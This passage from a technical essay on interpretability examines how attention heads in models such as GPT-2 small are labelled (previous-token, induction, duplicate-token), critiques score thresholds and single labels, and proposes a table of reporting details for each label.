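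Pande and colleagues explain the threshold as three times the attention on tokens outside the sieve, but their formula compares the sieve with all tokens, including those in the sieve. In a 20-token sentence with a five-token sieve, a sieve bias of 3 means that the sieve gets 75% of the attention, or nine times as much per token as the rest of the sentence. The two comparisons give closer results on longer texts.

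Using the test on GPT-2 small would require replacing *N* with the number of tokens available in each row. On 200-token sequences, a head that always gave 3% of its attention to the previous token would have a mean sieve bias of about 3, so this threshold would probably accept many more heads than the ten in the table above.

A significance test is more useful for comparing heads with similar scores. For example, L6H8 and L2H2 have previous-token scores of 0.490 and 0.485 on the same 128 sequences. A paired test on the per-sequence differences would show whether a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

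### Sorting by effect and then by eye

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, labelled the heads of a small two-layer model with a program and their own judgement. They replaced one head's output with its average and searched 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 tokens whose prediction suffered most. The program then tried to explain each of these tokens with one of four patterns:

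1. an induction pattern
2. a matching pair, such as an opening and a closing bracket
3. a common sequence of tokens with gaps in it
4. a common sequence without gaps

For each pattern, it typically checked whether the current token, the next token and the token with the largest attention weight fitted a template. It tried the patterns in this order and stopped at the first match.

The order of the checks affects the results. If "New York" appears twice in a passage, predicting the second "York" fits an induction pattern and is also a common sequence. The program counts it only as induction, so its totals for the later patterns are minimums. Running all four checks on every token would show how much the patterns overlap.

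The researchers then labelled each head by hand. They called a head a previous-token or current-token head if it attended strongly and systematically to that token, but they set no numerical threshold. In the first layer they found two previous-token heads and one current-token head. They put the other five in a catch-all class called "multigram" heads, because removing such a head tends to harm the prediction of common sequences. They also noted a difference that the labels don't show, which is that one previous-token head matters most for proper nouns and the other for dates and multiple spaces.

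This method is slow, and its labels depend on the judgement of the people applying it, but Wang, Hoogland and colleagues checked theirs independently. They plotted a measure of each head's complexity, roughly the amount of information needed to specify its weights, over the course of training. An automatic method then grouped the heads by the shapes of these curves, and the groups matched the hand-made labels. A cut-off on attention scores has no comparable support. However, the check covers only a very small kind of model, and nobody could inspect the thousands of heads in a large model by hand.

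They also found that the heads that finish training as previous-token, current-token and induction heads had earlier helped to predict simple common sequences. A head's label therefore applies only to the point in training at which it was assigned.

### One head, several labels

L10H7 in GPT-2 small is a "negative name mover" in Wang and colleagues' circuit, because it attends to names and lowers their probability as the next word. It also has an induction score of 0.367, about fifty times what evenly spread attention would give. On a repeated random sequence it often attends where an induction head would, but Wang and colleagues found that the negative name movers then lower the probability of the token that comes next. Olsson and colleagues' definition requires an induction head to raise that probability, so L10H7 doesn't meet it, although it would count as a moderate induction head by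 attention alone.

A single label can also leave out most of a head's attention. L0H1 is a duplicate-token head in both sets of labels, but it attends mostly to the current token on doubled random blocks. "Duplicate-token head" and "current-token head" are both accurate, though the second describes L0H1 better on this input.

The choice of cut-off partly determines how often labels overlap. The weights in a row sum to one, so a head's scores for different targets cannot add up to more than one if they are averaged over the same rows. A head can therefore have at most one label with a cut-off above 0.5, but up to ten with a cut-off of 0.1. Two studies of the same model can disagree about whether its heads are specialised or versatile just because they used different cut-offs. The limit does not apply to L0H5, whose current-token and duplicate-token scores are both above 0.6, because the two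 averages cover different rows.

Pande and colleagues tested each role separately, so a head could have several, and only about 9% of heads had none. On average, 71% of the heads that linked grammatically related words were also local heads. One head in layer 7 had eight of the nine detailed roles they tested. This doesn't show that the head has eight separate skills, because the threshold for each role is low, and Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to the short distances between related words.

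Other heads seem to have several behaviours. The early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that joins the pieces of split words also joins the pieces of split years and links newlines. The pieces of a word or year are usually next to each other, so those two behaviours raise its previous-token score. But the label "previous-token head" would leave out the newline behaviour and wrongly suggest that the head always attends one step back. A short list of behaviours, with each one's share of attention, would describe such a head better than the label with the highest score.

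### One label, several heads

Labelling heads one by one also assumes that each behaviour belongs to a particular head, but in one small language model with rotary position encoding, previous-token attention is spread across most of the heads in a layer.

L1H1 is the obvious previous-token head in this model. It has the highest score on both random tokens and ordinary text, and about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. Several other heads in the same layer also give that token a substantial share of their attention. To find out whether these heads share a mechanism, researchers split the layer's query and key weights into many simple parts, each of which responds to a single direction in a token's vector and can contribute to several heads. A head's attention logits are a sum of contributions, one for each pairing of a query part with a key part.

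One query part and one key part have larger weights than any other part in their matrices. They matter to the model's output on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Both have their largest weights in L1H1, but they also have substantial weights in other heads. Together they raise the logits of nearby tokens in several heads and have a weak or negative effect at longer distances.

The researchers then removed query parts one at a time and measured the average attention at each offset. Removing the prominent query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part made very little difference. On individual prompts, they also removed only the joint contribution of the prominent pair, which destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had a moderate or strong amount of it.

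This is good evidence that the heads share one mechanism, at least in this model. The mechanism favours recent tokens in general, and L1H1 comes closest to picking out the previous one. Every head in the layer except L1H4 seems to be involved to some degree. The heads mostly read different information from the tokens they attend to, so they don't appear to be copies of each other. A cut-off of 0.5 would label only L1H1, so the labels wouldn't show that other heads may be involved.

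The same query part also pairs with a key part that responds to punctuation, newlines and some common words such as "the". In most heads of the layer, this pairing directs attention to those tokens. In L1H1, it seems to increase attention to the current token when that token is one of them.

Nobody has shown that the previous-token heads in GPT-2 small share weights like this, and they could not all share the parts of a single layer because they are in five different layers. But attention to the previous token is also spread across many heads in this model. In an average row, L4H11 gives the previous token a weight of 0.99, while the next nine heads in the table give it a total of 3.7. Adding up the scores of all the heads in each layer would be an easy way to see behaviour that a list of the strongest heads leaves out.

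### What a label should state

Pande and colleagues describe Voita and colleagues' 90% rule in two ways that can label the same head differently. The first requires 90% of a head's attention to fall in a small neighbourhood. The second requires the largest weight to fall on a neighbouring token in at least 90% of cases. A head that always gives the previous token a weight of 0.4 and spreads the rest thinly meets the second definition but not the first.

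Anyone who uses a label should therefore be able to find the formula, the input, the length of the texts, the rows and positions left out, the cut-off and the scores of the other heads. For two of the heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled, this fits in a small table:

| | L4H11, previous-token head | L0H1, duplicate-token head |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | mean weight at offset 1 | mean weight on the copy 100 positions back |
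| Input | 128 random blocks, each repeated once, from token numbers 0 to 20,000 | the same |
| Length | 200 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Rows left out | the first, which has no previous token | the first 100, which have no earlier block |
| Score | 0.988 | 0.133 |
| Evenly spread attention | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Cut-off | ten highest scores | no number; three heads |
| Place among 144 heads | first; the next score is 0.533 | third; its neighbours score 0.660 and 0.045 |
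| Attention elsewhere | 0.012 in total | current-token score of 0.918 |

The table shows that L4H11 does almost nothing on this input except what its label describes, while L0H1 mostly does something else. The labels alone make the two heads look equally well established. For a model with published training checkpoints, the entry should also name the checkpoint.

The scores of all the other heads are the item that papers most often shorten to a top-ten list. For GPT-2 small, the full set has 144 numbers per score. With the full set, a reader who needs a cut-off of 0.3 instead of 0.5 can apply it without running the model again.
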